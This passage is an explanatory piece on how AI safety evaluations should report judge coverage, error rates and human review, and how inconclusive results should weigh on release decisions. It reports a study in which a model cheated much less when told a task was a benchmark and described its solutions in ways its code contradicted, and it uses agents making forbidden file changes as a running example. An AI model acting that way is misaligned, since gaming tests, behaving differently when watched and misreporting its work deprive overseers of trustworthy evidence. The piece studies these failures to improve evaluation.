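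A low rate on a test may also not hold in ordinary use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on one task that tempts agents to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. On the full benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models are tied on Gray Swan's tracker. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work.

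In the same post, the runs that the grader had flagged looked like false positives at first, because Fable 5.2 gave a plausible account of its solutions. A closer reading showed that the numbers in its code differed from the ones it had described. A reviewer who overruled the grader after skimming would have wrongly lowered the published rate.

### What a report should state

The table sets out a minimum, with invented entries for the example of 1,000 runs.

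| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | The agent changed a file it had been told not to change, counted once per run |
| Coverage | Verdicts on 900 of 1,000 runs; withheld on 100 because two judge models disagreed |
| Result | 4.4% to 5.1% after human review; the judges alone reported 18 failures in 900 runs |
| Human agreement | On 200 runs that two people labelled separately, both flagged 18, one flagged 6 and neither flagged 176 |
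| Judge error by condition | Coding tasks: missed 4 of 50 failures, flagged 2 of 100 clean runs. Web tasks: missed 19 of 50, flagged 9 of 100 |
| Who read what | Two reviewers read the 100 withheld runs and the 18 reported failures; one read 300 random passes; nobody read the other 582 |
| What reviewers saw | The full transcript, with the judges' labels hidden until they had answered |

Reports need to count a judge's false positives and false negatives separately because they can cancel out in the overall rate. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but those 24 errors shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points. The paper also discloses that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, so readers know to discount the labellers' reported agreement with the judge.

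Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations, so the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. The company's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers seeking grants to calibrate automated graders against human experts' labels, report the agreement and inspect a sample of transcripts by hand. It also suggests grading with a different model from the one under test, and counts both harmful replies and needless refusals as failures.

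That guidance doesn't recommend reporting coverage or the judge's error rates by condition. A grader that withheld verdicts on the hardest tenth of cases could follow its recommendation on agreement with experts and still produce the misleading 2.0%. The suggested sample sizes, at least 100 items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simple ones, are also small for measuring rare failures. A hundred independent items with no failures would only show that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

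NIST puts more weight on letting outsiders check the work. It recommends sharing transcripts, or a representative subset if the evaluator wants to keep some tasks private. Evaluators who can't share any can still publish the configurations they ran and how they reviewed transcripts for cheating. After the loophole in the project history was discovered in SWE-bench, public logs allowed other people to measure its effect, which they couldn't have done with even a complete summary table.

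*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what the researchers measured in any reported evaluation and what claims that supports. In the example, they measured the rate of forbidden file changes on these tasks, which supports a claim about that behaviour under similar conditions. The result doesn't support a claim that the agent is honest, since nobody checked whether it admitted the changes.

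### Inconclusive results in release decisions

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to say beforehand what result would stop the release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside AI companies try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report their findings publicly. Suppose the claim is that an agent makes forbidden file changes in fewer than 5% of runs. Bounds of 1.8% to 11.8% on that rate neither verify nor falsify the claim. The same bounds would be enough to support the claim without any more reading if the limit were 15%, or to reject it if the limit were 1%.

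When the bounds fall on both sides of the limit, a cautious default is to treat the claim as unproven and delay the release, which amounts to counting every withheld case as a failure. The main argument for this default is that the developer usually controls the test. If inconclusive results allowed a release, a developer could pass by using a vague rubric, keeping poor logs or reading very little. A delay is also easier to undo than a serious accident.

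The permissive default lets the release go ahead unless the known failures exceed the limit. Its defenders can point out that every large evaluation has some unresolved cases, so a strict enough tool would block every model, including one safer than the model already in use. A cautious default can also damage the evaluation, because counting each "cannot tell" against a release gives the team a reason to make its judge guess. The uncertainty then disappears from the report without being resolved.

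The cautious default is much easier to defend when a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm. The permissive default is reasonable for a mild failure that users would notice and the developer could quickly fix, if somebody monitors the model after release and has the authority to withdraw it.

The company should also find out whether more work would settle the question. Reading the 100 withheld runs at 20 minutes each would take one person about 33 hours, a small burden compared with delaying a release. Reading won't help if the logs are incomplete or reviewers disagree about what counts as a failure.

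In the example, reading brings the rate to 4.8%, just under the limit. Even if every label is correct, 48 failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with an underlying rate between about 3.6% and 6.3%, so the result doesn't prove that the agent's underlying rate is below the limit. A safety buffer helps when a result is this close. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends one for thresholds on what models can do, with a lower bound that triggers a reassessment and an upper bound that serves as a conservative commitment. A company might apply the same idea to failure rates by investigating further whenever the upper end of the interval exceeds 3% and refusing to release when it exceeds 5%.

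Release also doesn't have to be all or nothing, since Anthropic uses safety evaluations to decide which safeguards to ship with a model as well as whether to deploy it. If it were still unclear how often an agent makes forbidden file changes, the team could release it with write access only to a copy of the project and have a person approve each change before it reached the original. That would limit the harm while the team finished reading. The published result should remain "inconclusive" until then, because a safeguard reduces the damage from a failure but doesn't measure how often the agent fails.
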